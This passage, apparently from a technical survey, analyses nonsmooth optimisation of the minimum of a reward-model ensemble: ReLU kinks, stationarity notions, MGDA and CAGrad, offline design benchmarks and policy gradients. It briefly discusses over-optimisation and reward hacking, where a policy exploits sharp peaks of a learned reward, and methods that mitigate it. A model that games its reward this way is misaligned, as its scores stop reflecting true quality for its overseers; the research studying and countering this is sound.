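$$\varepsilon_i(y) > q(y^*) - q(y) \quad\text{for every member } i.$$

So even a member that overrates $y$ can block it, provided that its error is no larger than $y$'s real shortfall in quality.

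## Where neural networks break smoothness assumptions

The conditions in the previous section assume that every reward model is smooth, and the standard convergence theorems for gradient methods assume that the whole objective is. Some neural networks have kinks of their own, and even smooth ones can have gradients that change so quickly that the theorems guarantee very little.

### What a Lipschitz gradient guarantees

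Suppose the gradient of an objective $f$ changes at a rate of at most $L$. A step of $\nabla f(z)/L$ then always gains a definite amount:

$$f\big(z + \tfrac1L\nabla f(z)\big) - f(z) \;\ge\; \frac{|\nabla f(z)|^2}{2L}.$$

*Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) states the same inequality for minimisation. If the objective can rise by at most $\Delta$ in total, then within $T$ steps the optimiser visits at least one point where the gradient norm is at most $\sqrt{2L\Delta/T}$. With $L = 10$ and $\Delta = 1$, reaching a norm of 0.01 takes at most 200,000 steps. The theorem guarantees a small gradient, but not a score close to the best one.

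Both the inequality and the guarantee fail at a kink. The function $-|z|$, which is the minimum of $z$ and $-z$, peaks at zero, and its gradient has norm 1 everywhere else. An optimiser that starts at $0.3s$ and takes steps of length $s$ moves to $-0.7s$, where the score is lower, then back to $0.3s$, and repeats this cycle forever. A smaller $s$ keeps it closer to the peak, but the gradient norm stays at 1. A developer who waits for a small gradient before stopping will therefore never stop, even if the score is already close to its maximum.

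### Upward kinks inside a member

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs $\mathrm{relu}(t) = \max(t,0)$. Networks that alternate these units with linear maps are piecewise linear in their input, with kinks where a unit's input passes through zero. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit with a positive output weight bends the score upwards, like a valley, and a unit with a negative weight bends it downwards, like a ridge. Trained networks usually have both. Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona (2023), in *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion*, note that networks with ReLUs or max-pooling (a layer that keeps the largest of several values) cannot be smooth, so theorems that assume smoothness offer only intuition about them.

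Upward kinks break the hull condition for the minimum. Suppose the two members are $|z|$ and $2|z|$, each of which a network with two ReLUs can compute exactly. They tie at zero, and their minimum is $|z|$. The gradients near zero are $\pm1$ and $\pm2$, so their convex hull contains zero and the condition holds there. But a step in either direction raises both members. If the members were smooth, only their maximum could have a V-shaped valley like this.

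The formula for the slope survives in a more general form:

$$f'(z;d) = \min_{i\in I} r_i'(z;d).$$

Its proof needs each active member to have a slope in direction $d$, but doesn't need a gradient. ReLU networks qualify because a composition of directionally differentiable functions is directionally differentiable, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain using a slightly stronger definition that also allows curved approaches to the point. So a point is directionally stationary for the minimum if, in every direction, some active member has a slope of zero or less.

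That condition is correct but much harder to check. For smooth members, each slope is linear in $d$, so a single weighted average of gradients is enough to check every direction at once. But if $m$ units have an input of exactly zero at the point, they can divide the directions into as many as $2^m$ regions, each with its own linear formula for the slope.

### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

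Software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in turn. At zero, ReLU has no derivative, and the usual convention is to put in 0. Consider

$$g(z) = \mathrm{relu}(z) - \mathrm{relu}(-z) = z.$$

The function $\mathrm{relu}(z) - \mathrm{relu}(-z)$ is a straight line with slope 1. But at $z=0$ the software uses the chain rule to get $\mathrm{relu}'(0) + \mathrm{relu}'(0) = 0$, which wrongly indicates a stationary point. Setting $\mathrm{relu}'(0) = 1$ would give 2. Setting it to $1/2$ gives the right slope for this formula but $3/4$ if the same line is written as $\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(z)) - \mathrm{relu}(-z)$, so the result depends on how the programmer wrote the function.

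Clarke gradients don't fix this, because their sum rule is only an inclusion. At zero, each of the two terms in $g$ has Clarke subdifferential $[0,1]$. Their sum is $[0,2]$, which strictly contains the true subdifferential $\{1\}$.

Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, change the definition of a derivative to fit what the software does. A conservative field assigns a set of vectors $D(z)$ to every point, such that along any path $z(t)$,

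$$\frac{d}{dt} f(z(t)) = v\cdot z'(t) \quad\text{for every } v\in D(z(t)),$$

at almost every time $t$. (They also require the sets to be closed and bounded and to contain the limits of vectors from nearby points.) For $g$, the field can be $\{1\}$ everywhere except at zero, where it is $\{0,1\}$. A path that crosses zero is there only for an instant, which doesn't count. A path that rests at zero has $z' = 0$, so any vector gives the correct rate of change. The wrong answer at zero therefore does no harm to calculations along a path.

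Bolte and Pauwels prove that a conservative field equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere and that its convex hull contains the Clarke subdifferential at every point. Zero therefore lies in the hull at every local maximum, but also at some false stationary points, such as $z=0$ for $g$.

Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018) also prove a convergence theorem without smoothness in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*. If an optimiser follows a noisy Clarke subgradient at each step, then with probability one every accumulation point of its path is Clarke stationary. The theorem requires that the path stay bounded, that the noise average zero, and that the step sizes shrink, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares (as with $1/k$).

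Tame functions are, roughly, those whose graphs consist of finitely many well-behaved pieces. The functions that standard networks compute are tame, and so is the minimum of any finite number of them. Some such restriction is necessary. Davis and colleagues cite a function of one variable whose Clarke subdifferential is the unit interval at every point, so every point is Clarke stationary. Bolte and Pauwels use conservative fields to extend the theory to the gradients that software actually returns.

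This guarantee is weak for the minimum of ReLU reward models. It gives no convergence rate, excludes the fixed step sizes that developers often use, and allows the optimiser to stop at a local minimum of the objective.

In practice, optimisers rarely land exactly on a kink. Cutkosky and colleagues point out that a random shift of up to $p$ in any direction leads to a differentiable point with probability one. If the function's slope never exceeds $G$, the average score over such shifts differs from the original score by at most $pG$. Valley bottoms are also unstable, because the gradient just beside one points away from it. The exceptions are mostly artificial, such as an optimiser that starts at $z=0$ on $g$ and never moves. At a peak of the minimum, however, a kink can cause problems even if the optimiser never lands on it. In the example with $-|z|$, the optimiser crosses the kink at every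 step without landing on it.

### Smooth activations and large curvature

Most current language models, and the reward models built from them, use smooth activation functions such as GELU or SiLU, so their gradients exist everywhere. But SiLU, which is $t\,\sigma(t)$, is a rounded ReLU, and the network's weights determine how rounded it is. The function $\mathrm{silu}(st)/s$ differs from $\mathrm{relu}(t)$ by at most $0.28/s$, and its second derivative at zero is $s/2$. At $s=100$, the function is within 0.003 of a ReLU, and its smoothness constant $L$ is at least 50.

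For training, where the weights change, there may be no finite $L$. Even a linear network with two weights and the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ has a second derivative of $2w_2^2$ with respect to $w_1$, which grows without limit as $w_2$ increases. The policy objective has the same problem. The previous section's bound $L = R(c_1+c_2)$ came to $1.5R$ for a policy with one parameter per response, but for a neural network policy, $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the weights and may be very large.

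Experiments suggest that this matters in practice. On the simple loss $\tfrac12az^2$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies $z$ by $1-\eta a$ at each step, so it diverges if the curvature $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$. A developer following smooth theory would therefore choose $\eta$ below $2/L$. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, while training several architectures at a range of step sizes. The sharpness typically rose until it reached about $2/\eta$. So the curvature an optimiser meets depends on the step size, and a developer can't simply measure it first and then choose a step size to suit it.

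Training still worked, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe its typical course in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*: the loss oscillates but converges in the long run, and the final sharpness is just below $2/\eta$. They constructed a simple function that behaves the same way and proved, for a large region around its minima, why the sharpness ends there. This finding applies to gradient descent on the full dataset. With random batches, the sharpness doesn't level off at one value, though step size and batch size still influence it strongly. RLHF adds sampled responses and adaptive step sizes, so the evidence is indirect for the policies considered here.

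A weaker assumption from 2019, $(L_0,L_1)$-smoothness, lets curvature grow with the gradient, up to a size of $L_0 + L_1|\nabla f|$. The function $e^z$ satisfies it with $L_0=0$ and $L_1=1$, although no fixed $L$ bounds its curvature. This helps where steep regions are also strongly curved, but a rounded minimum can be strongly curved at its peak, where the gradient is zero. For example, the soft minimum of $z$ and $-z$ at temperature $\beta$ is $-\beta\log\cosh(z/\beta)$. Its curvature at the peak, $z=0$, is $1/\beta$ in size, so $L_0$ must be at least $1/\beta$.

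### Text has no small steps

All of this assumes a variable that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but a text response can only change by whole tokens. A response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 5 million neighbours that differ by one replaced token. The nearest equivalent of a stationary point is a response for which no single replacement raises the lowest score across the reward models. A reward model has a gradient with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens, but most points between those vectors don't correspond to any text. An optimiser can use the gradient to choose which replacements to try, but it has to rescore the response to find out whether one helps.

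As the previous section showed, ordinary policy training never differentiates the reward model, so kinks in the reward as a function of the model's input don't affect training. But the output of a policy network with ReLUs has kinks as a function of the network's weights, even with just one reward model.

### Stationarity within a radius

Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee the usual goal, a point with a small gradient, for all Lipschitz, directionally differentiable functions. For any algorithm, any number of steps and any $\varepsilon<1$, there is a function on which the algorithm will more likely than not fail to find any point with a Clarke subgradient of norm $\varepsilon$ or less. The proof uses functions like a zigzag of straight segments, whose slope has the same magnitude everywhere except at the corners. Two such functions can agree at every point the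 algorithm has evaluated and still have their corners in different places.

They replace the goal with one based on a 1977 idea of Goldstein's. A point $z$ is $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-stationary if the convex hull of all Clarke subgradients within distance $\delta$ of it contains a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$. For $-|z|$ with $\delta = 0.01$, $z = 0.003$ qualifies even with $\varepsilon = 0$, because the gradients $1$ and $-1$ both occur within the radius and their hull contains $0$. For the minimum of several smooth members, this extends the hull condition to near-ties. If no member's slope exceeds $G$, a member can have the lowest score somewhere within the radius only if its score at $z$ is within $2G\delta$ of the lowest score at $z$.

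The algorithm cannot use the gradient at the start of a step to predict the gain, as is usual. Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead use the gradient at a random point along the step. In the move from $0.3s$ to $-0.7s$ on $-|z|$, the starting gradient predicts a gain of $s$. A random point has gradient $-1$ with probability 0.3 and $1$ with probability 0.7, so the average prediction is a loss of $0.4s$, which equals the actual loss.

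Their method needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}\delta^{-1}$ gradient evaluations when the gradients are noisy, ignoring constants and logarithms. Cutkosky and colleagues reduced this to $\varepsilon^{-3}\delta^{-1}$ and proved that no method can improve on that rate when $\varepsilon$ is at most on the order of $\delta$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the newer expression equals 100,000. For a smooth function, setting $\delta$ in proportion to $\varepsilon/L$ gives a point where the ordinary gradient is small, at the best possible rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

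The guarantee is still modest because, like Clarke stationarity, it covers the bottom of a valley as well as a peak. A $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-stationary point also doesn't have to lie within $\delta$ of a point that is nearly stationary in the ordinary sense. Zhang, Lin and colleagues cite a result of Ohad Shamir's that finding one that does can take a number of steps exponential in the dimension.

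Much stronger conclusions are possible when the objective has more structure. In *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, Soleymani and Jaillet (2026) study controllers that minimise the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency. With the signs reversed, this is the same as maximising a minimum. The objective is regular, and a change of variables reveals an underlying convex problem. Under technical conditions, a controller with a subgradient of size $\varepsilon$ is therefore within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of the best. No comparable convex structure is known for learned reward models.

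### How hard it is to test a point

It is easy to test whether a point is stationary for the minimum of five smooth members, because finding the shortest weighted average of at most five gradients is a small quadratic programme. For ReLU networks in general, *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that testing for approximate Fréchet stationarity is co-NP-hard, even for a loss built from two convolutions, a ReLU and max-pooling. Exact Fréchet stationarity coincides with directional stationarity for these functions. An improving direction is easy to verify once found, but showing that none exists may require searching exponentially many regions.

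Clarke stationarity is no easier to test. The problem is NP-hard for piecewise-linear functions, and *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) shows that it is also W[1]-hard in the dimension. Under standard assumptions, this means that no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the input size, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the dimension. The paper proves the same for losses of shallow convolutional networks.

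These worst-case results concern prescribed points. At a typical point the function is differentiable and the test is trivial, but the results limit what anyone can certify about a point where many units are at a kink at once.

Jin, Wang and Chen (2025) observe in *Nonconvex Nonsmooth Multicomposite Optimization and Its Applications to Recurrent Neural Networks* that direct methods can generally guarantee only Clarke stationary points, so they reformulate the problem. They treat every layer's output as a separate variable and penalise any mismatch with what the layer should compute. With large enough penalties, directionally stationary points of the new problem correspond to those of the original. They apply this to a recurrent network with one hidden layer, but a large language model would need a vast number of extra variables.

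### What two recent methods assume

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that over-optimisation often leads to sharp peaks of the learned reward. They subtract a multiple of $\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$ from the policy's objective to steer training towards flatter peaks.

Part of their argument needs little smoothness. Suppose the true reward can differ by at most $b$ between two similar responses, but the reward model separates them by more than $K > b$. If a fraction $P$ of the response pairs drawn from the policy are like this, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

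$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(b)\big)^2 P.$$

With $K=3$, $b=0.5$ and $P=0.1$, that is about 0.02. Excessive sharpness implies error, but the reward model can also be wrong in flat regions. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might even favour such a region.

The link from the policy's weights to its responses is more fragile, because it assumes a policy with Gaussian noise $Z$ over continuous actions and a learned reward whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $L_r$. The resulting bound on the reward's slope includes the term $L_r\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$. The gradient of a hard minimum or maximum generally jumps where members tie, which makes $L_r$ infinite. For the soft minimum of $z$ and $-z$ at $\beta=0.01$, $L_r$ is 100, so with average noise of 0.1 the bound exceeds 10, although the slope never exceeds 1. Ackermann and colleagues also note that text is discrete and that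 distance between responses is difficult to define.

Sharpness is also a dubious warning sign for an ensemble. In the previous section's example with errors $+2v$ and $-v$, the minimum of the reward models has a kinked peak exactly at the true optimum. As the argument implies, the minimum is inaccurate at the points beside the peak, but a preference for flat peaks would count against a peak that is in the right place.

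The experimental evidence for the gradient penalty is stronger than the theory. On instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, a 3-billion-parameter policy beat reference responses 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty and 52.8% with a KL penalty, each at its best tested strength. On school mathematics marked by a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5% accuracy. Training lowered this to 1.9% without regularisation, but raised it to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. The policies were small, and none of the runs optimised the minimum of an ensemble. The penalty is also zero at every exact stationary point, sharp or flat, so any preference for flat peaks must arise before the policy reaches one.

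Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, optimise a different worst case: the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of a policy's responses, all scored by one reward model. In their formula,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\eta\,\Big\{\eta - \tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

the only kink comes from the inner maximum. They prove that training approaches a stationary point, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The proof assumes that the networks have Lipschitz gradients wherever the algorithm goes, which excludes ReLUs in general.

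It also requires the negated objective to be weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic makes it convex. The objective being maximised can then have sharp ridges but not sharp valleys. A minimum of smooth members would qualify, but a member equal to $|z|$ would not. Liu, Wu and colleagues derive weak convexity by treating each response as fixed and then averaging over responses, but the probabilities in that average also depend on the policy's weights. This step can be repaired by moving each probability $p\ge0$ inside the maximum, since $p\max(c,0) = \max(pc,0)$. Their other assumptions then give weak convexity with a larger constant.

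Weak convexity allows a better measure of progress than the gradient norm. The Moreau envelope of a loss $F$ is

$$F_\lambda(\theta) = \min_{\theta'}\Big\{F(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\lambda}|\theta'-\theta|^2\Big\},$$

and a small gradient of $F_\lambda$ means that a nearly stationary point is close by. For $F = |\theta|$ with $\lambda = 0.1$, the envelope's gradient at $\theta = 0.003$ is 0.03, whereas the gradient of $F$ itself is 1.

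The assumption of a fixed Lipschitz constant is harder to defend, even for networks with smooth activations. The theorem sets the step size $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so longer training means smaller steps. If the sharpness rose to $2/\eta$, as it did in the 2021 experiments, the Lipschitz constant would grow like $\sqrt T$ and could cancel the theorem's convergence rate. Those experiments used supervised losses and full batches, so whether this happens in RLHF is an open question.

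## How gradient methods behave on the minimum of an ensemble

Plain gradient ascent on a minimum is easy to program. At each step the optimiser scores the current point $z_t$ with every member, finds the lowest score and moves along that member's gradient:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,\nabla r_j(z_t), \qquad j = \arg\min_i r_i(z_t).$$

The other members' gradients have no influence on that step. When another member's score becomes the lowest, the direction of travel changes abruptly.

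### Oscillation across a tie

The function $\min(2v,-v)$ contains the two opposed errors from the earlier two-feature example, without the quality term. It peaks at $v=0$. Gradient ascent from $v=0.25$ with step size $\eta=0.1$ goes as follows.

| Step | $v$ | $2v$ | $-v$ | Slope of the lowest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −1 |
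| 3 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 | −1 |

From here the optimiser repeats the positions 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05 forever, and its score never rises above −0.05, which is below the peak. One step in three follows the first member and two in three follow the second. These shares are the weights that make the weighted average of the two gradients zero, because the optimiser stays within a bounded range and its steps must therefore cancel in the long run.

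The harm from this oscillation depends on the step size. In the full example the objective is $q(u,v)+\min(2v,-v)$, and both members have the same slope in $u$, so $u$ moves steadily to its best value of 1. From $(0,0)$ with the same step size, $v$ stays between −0.1 and 0.2, which loses at most 0.02 of the attainable quality of 0.5. At $\eta=0.5$, $v$ eventually alternates between almost 0 and almost 1, and at $v=1$ the whole gain is lost.

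Shortening each step until the score rises is a common safeguard for smooth functions, but it makes things worse here. At $(0,0)$ the two members tie, with gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$. A step of $t$ along the first gradient changes the minimum by $-t-2.5t^2$, and a step of $t$ along the second changes it by $-t-t^2$. Both changes are negative however short the step, so the optimiser never leaves the start, even though the direction $(1,0)$ raises the minimum at rate 1. The fixed step succeeds here because it allows the score to fall temporarily.

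### Shrinking steps and smoothing

If the steps shrink, the oscillation shrinks with them. For concave members a short calculation gives the price. Let $D$ be the distance from the start to a maximiser and $G$ the steepest slope. Each step changes the squared distance to the maximiser by at most $-2\eta\cdot\text{gap}+\eta^2G^2$, where the gap is the shortfall in score. A squared distance can't become negative, so the smallest gap in $T$ steps is at most

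$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

The best fixed step size for a given $T$ is $\eta = D/(G\sqrt T)$, which leaves a gap of at most $DG/\sqrt T$. Reducing this bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. Neural reward models aren't concave, so shrinking step sizes guarantee only convergence to Clarke stationary points, without a rate, as described in the previous section.

The soft minimum avoids the abrupt change of direction. Its gradient is $\sum_i w_i\nabla r_i$, where the $w_i$ are the adversary's weights from earlier, proportional to $e^{-r_i/\beta}$, so near a tie every low-scoring member contributes. For $2v$ and $-v$ at $\beta=0.2$, ascent from 0.15 with step 0.1 goes to 0.079, 0.049 and 0.046, where it settles. That is the peak of the soft minimum, which lies $\beta\log 2/3$ to the right of the true peak. A lower temperature reduces this displacement but sharpens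 the bend. In one dimension the second derivative is

$$r_{\text{soft}}'' = \sum_i w_i r_i'' - \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_w(r_i'),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_w$ is the variance of the members' slopes under the weights $w_i$. In the example the curvature at the peak is $2/\beta$ in size, so the optimiser settles only if its step size is below $\beta$. At $\beta=0.05$ and step 0.1 the oscillation is back. A stationary point of the soft minimum is one where the weighted gradients cancel, and as $\beta$ falls to zero, limits of such points satisfy the hull condition for the hard minimum.

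### Combining the gradients

Two further methods use every member's gradient at every step. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 for problems with several objectives, looks for the direction in which the slowest member improves fastest. With $g_i=\nabla r_i(z)$ it solves

$$\max_d\,\Big\{\min_i\, g_i\cdot d-\tfrac12|d|^2\Big\},$$

and the solution is the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients. When the hull contains many dimensions but few members, it is cheaper to search for the members' weights than for $d$ itself. Kolli (2023), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, did this for designs with thousands of variables, which left only six weights to find.

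MGDA moves along the shortest vector in the convex hull of the members' gradients. The members' scores don't affect this vector, so MGDA does not necessarily climb their minimum. On $\min(2v,-v)$ at $v=0.25$, for example, the gradients are 2 and −1, their hull contains zero, and MGDA stops 0.25 below the peak. It stops wherever no direction raises all the members to first order. For concave members these are essentially the Pareto optimal points, where one member's score can rise only if another's falls, and the starting point determines which of them MGDA reaches. MGDA can climb the minimum if the hull includes only the gradients of members whose scores are within a small margin of the lowest. The shortest vector is also never longer than the shortest gradient, so a single member on a plateau halts progress for all of them.

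Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) comes from work on training one network for several tasks. It also maximises the slowest improvement, but keeps $d$ near the mean gradient $g_0$:

$$\max_d\,\min_i\, g_i\cdot d \quad\text{subject to}\quad |d-g_0|\le c\,|g_0|, \qquad 0\le c<1.$$

Every update direction $d$ that CAGrad permits satisfies $d\cdot g_0\ge(1-c)|g_0|^2$, so a small enough step always raises the mean score, and the method stops only where the mean is stationary. Setting $c=0$ gives ordinary ascent on the mean. A positive $c$ changes the path the optimiser takes and possibly which peak of the mean it reaches.

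In the two-feature example, starting from $(0,0)$, the methods behave as follows.

| Method | First direction | Final position | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.375 |
| Minimum, step 0.1 | (1, 2) or (1, −1) | oscillates around (1, 0) | 0.48 to 0.5 |
| Soft minimum, $\beta=0.2$ | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.04) | 0.499 |
| MGDA | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (1.40, 0.10) | (1, 0.5) | 0.375 |

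MGDA's perfect result is partly luck. From $(0,0.5)$ it would go to $(1,0.5)$ and do no better than the mean.

### Reaching directionally stationary points

With ReLU members, a Clarke stationary point can be the bottom of a valley. Greenstein and Hallak (2026), in *Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step*, add one random trial to each iteration of any existing method. The trial draws a direction $d$ and a length $t$, and counts as successful only if

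$$f(z+td) > f(z)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2$$

for a fixed $\gamma>0$. The algorithm then takes the better of the trial point and the existing method's proposal. With probability one, every accumulation point is directionally stationary. The function must be bounded above, locally Lipschitz and have directional derivatives, which the minimum of ReLU networks does.

The proof shows that no accumulation point has an improving direction. Each successful step of length $t$ raises the score by at least $\gamma t^2/2$, and the score is bounded above, so the lengths of successful steps must tend to zero. If an accumulation point had an improving direction, steps in a fixed range of lengths would succeed from every point nearby, and random sampling would find such steps infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

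The guarantee doesn't cover how long this takes. In a test on sparse regression, an existing method failed the check for directional stationarity on 99 of 100 problems without the random trials and on 4 with them. Those trials favoured the coordinate axes, which suits sparse problems. When Greenstein and Hallak drew directions uniformly, almost no trial succeeded. This is a serious limitation for a reward model of unknown structure, where uniform directions are the natural choice.

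*Randomized and Oracle-Based Feasible Directions Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Constrained Optimization*, their second paper of 2026, gives a derivative-free method that minimises a smooth function minus a convex one by searching along a finite set of directions. Maximising the maximum of smooth members has that form, but maximising their minimum does not. For the maximum, checking both directions along every axis is enough to tell whether any direction gives an increase to first order. The same check can fail for the minimum. For example, $\min(2u-v,\,2v-u)$ falls in both directions along each axis from the origin but rises along the diagonal $(1,1)$.

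### Evidence from offline design

These kinks matter most in offline design, where researchers have a fixed dataset of designs with measured values, train a model to predict the value, and run gradient ascent on the design itself. Kolli compared ascent on one model with four ways of using an ensemble of six models that had the same architecture and were trained on different subsets of the data. The five tasks were to design DNA sequences of length 8 and length 10 that bind to a protein (TF Bind, two tasks), drug-like molecules (ChEMBL), the 5,126 weights of a controller for a simulated hopping robot, and the body shape of a simulated four-legged robot (Ant). Each method started from the 128 best designs in the training data and updated each one for 200 steps. Kolli chose the step sizes by looking at plots of the predicted scores.

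The table gives the true scores of the best and median designs, scaled so that 0 is the worst score in the full dataset and 1 is the best.

| | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | ChEMBL | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.976 / 0.758 | 0.682 / 0.568 | 0.808 / 0.740 | 1.544 / 0.658 | 0.807 / 0.415 |
| Mean | 0.973 / 0.750 | 0.754 / 0.685 | 0.777 / 0.770 | 2.829 / 0.655 | 0.944 / 0.689 |
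| Minimum | 0.976 / 0.737 | 0.726 / 0.688 | 0.788 / 0.685 | 3.040 / 0.646 | 0.977 / 0.707 |
| MGDA | 0.979 / 0.683 | 0.734 / 0.686 | 0.800 / 0.760 | 3.579 / 0.650 | 0.949 / 0.735 |
| CAGrad | 0.976 / 0.811 | 0.735 / 0.692 | 0.774 / 0.768 | 2.815 / 0.629 | 0.924 / 0.704 |

Kolli claims "significant improvement" in average and median scores for both MGDA and CAGrad in the abstract, but the results in the tables are much more mixed. On TF Bind 8, MGDA had the lowest median and the lowest average of all five methods. On Hopper, CAGrad had the lowest median and the single model had the highest. CAGrad had the highest average score on the two DNA tasks, MGDA on the two robot tasks, and the plain mean on ChEMBL. Kolli also says oscillation is a drawback of optimising the minimum, but doesn't measure it. The best design found using the minimum beat the best found using the mean on four of the five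 tasks.

This single-author study has no repeated runs or error bars, and it uses a random forest as the ground truth on ChEMBL. It gives fairly good evidence that an ensemble can do much better than one model. On Ant, the average raw score was 19 for one model and between 237 and 306 for the ensembles. Its results aren't enough to rank the ways of combining gradients.

Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) give a sense of how much results vary between runs in *Design-Bench*, the benchmark from which Kolli took the tasks. They ran gradient ascent on the minimum and the mean of five models, eight times per task. The best designs' scores under the two rules differed by less than one standard deviation on all eight tasks. On Hopper, the standard deviation for the minimum was 0.589, larger than the gap of 0.539 between MGDA and the minimum in Kolli's single runs.

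On Ant, using the minimum reduced the damage from over-optimisation, but even its best design scored below the best in the training data, which scored 0.565. After gradient ascent from the top designs, the best scored 0.293 with one model, 0.445 with the mean and 0.479 with the minimum. The minimum's median design scored only 0.185. Kolli's much higher Ant scores came from a similar ensemble with different settings, so tuning may matter more than the choice between minimum and mean.

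A conservative objective model deals with overestimates during training instead. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train one network $\hat f$ with the loss

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat f(z)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ascent}}[\hat f(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat f(z)]\big),$$

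where $y$ is the measured value. The middle term lowers the predictions for designs that gradient ascent on the current network has just found, and the last term keeps predictions for real data from sinking too. The final search uses the same number of ascent steps as training, 50, so that it stays in the region where the network has learned caution. An ensemble's minimum helps only if some member happens to be sceptical of a bad design, whereas this method looks for the overrated designs and corrects them. In the Design-Bench comparison it reached 0.944 on Ant and 2.056 on Hopper, against 0.479 and 1.391 for the minimum, but did worse on superconducting materials, 0.439 against 0.506.

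Later work has mostly moved away from the minimum. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) describes ensembles that average their members' predictions and whose members exchange training samples. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) adds a penalty on the model's gradient norm, which raised the mean ensemble's scores on four tasks by 0.002 to 0.059. The largest gain was about one standard deviation.

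In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a single model to rank good designs above poor ones instead of predicting their values. It scored 0.941 on Ant, compared with 0.479 for the ensemble minimum in Design-Bench, but only matched the minimum's 0.506 on superconductors. They also argue that no offline method is reliable when the best designs lie far from the data. They prove only that an upper bound on the ranking error grows with this distance, which doesn't show that the error must be large. In their experiment on a two-dimensional test function, the error itself grew with distance.

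Plain gradient ascent can work even on a single model. In *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it produced surprisingly good sequences. The true score improved markedly at first, while the predicted score rose throughout. A developer who stops early enough may keep most of such a gain.

### Policy gradients on text

Policy training on text never differentiates the reward models' scores, so ties between them don't cause oscillation. Oscillation can occur when the objective is the policy-level worst case (the lowest of the members' average scores), because training switches between members as their averages cross. Taking the minimum can also change how widely scores vary across sampled responses, which affects how fast the policy learns.

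For a softmax policy with one parameter per response, the gradient's component for response $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is now the average score over the policy's responses. Its squared length is at most the variance of the scores under the policy. If all likely responses score about the same, there is almost nothing to climb. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a version for language models. Under training in very small steps, the time until the expected reward rises by a fixed amount is at least of order

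$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. This holds for true quality as well as for the score being optimised. An eightfold drop in variance doubles the bound. A small initial gradient wouldn't be enough for the proof, since it might grow quickly, so they show that the higher derivatives are small too.

In the main experiment, a larger reward model stood in for true quality, and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy was trained separately against each of six others, all normalised to a common scale. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores. One of the six ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses nearly equal scores, and training against it produced much slower progress than training against less accurate models. With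 longer training, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

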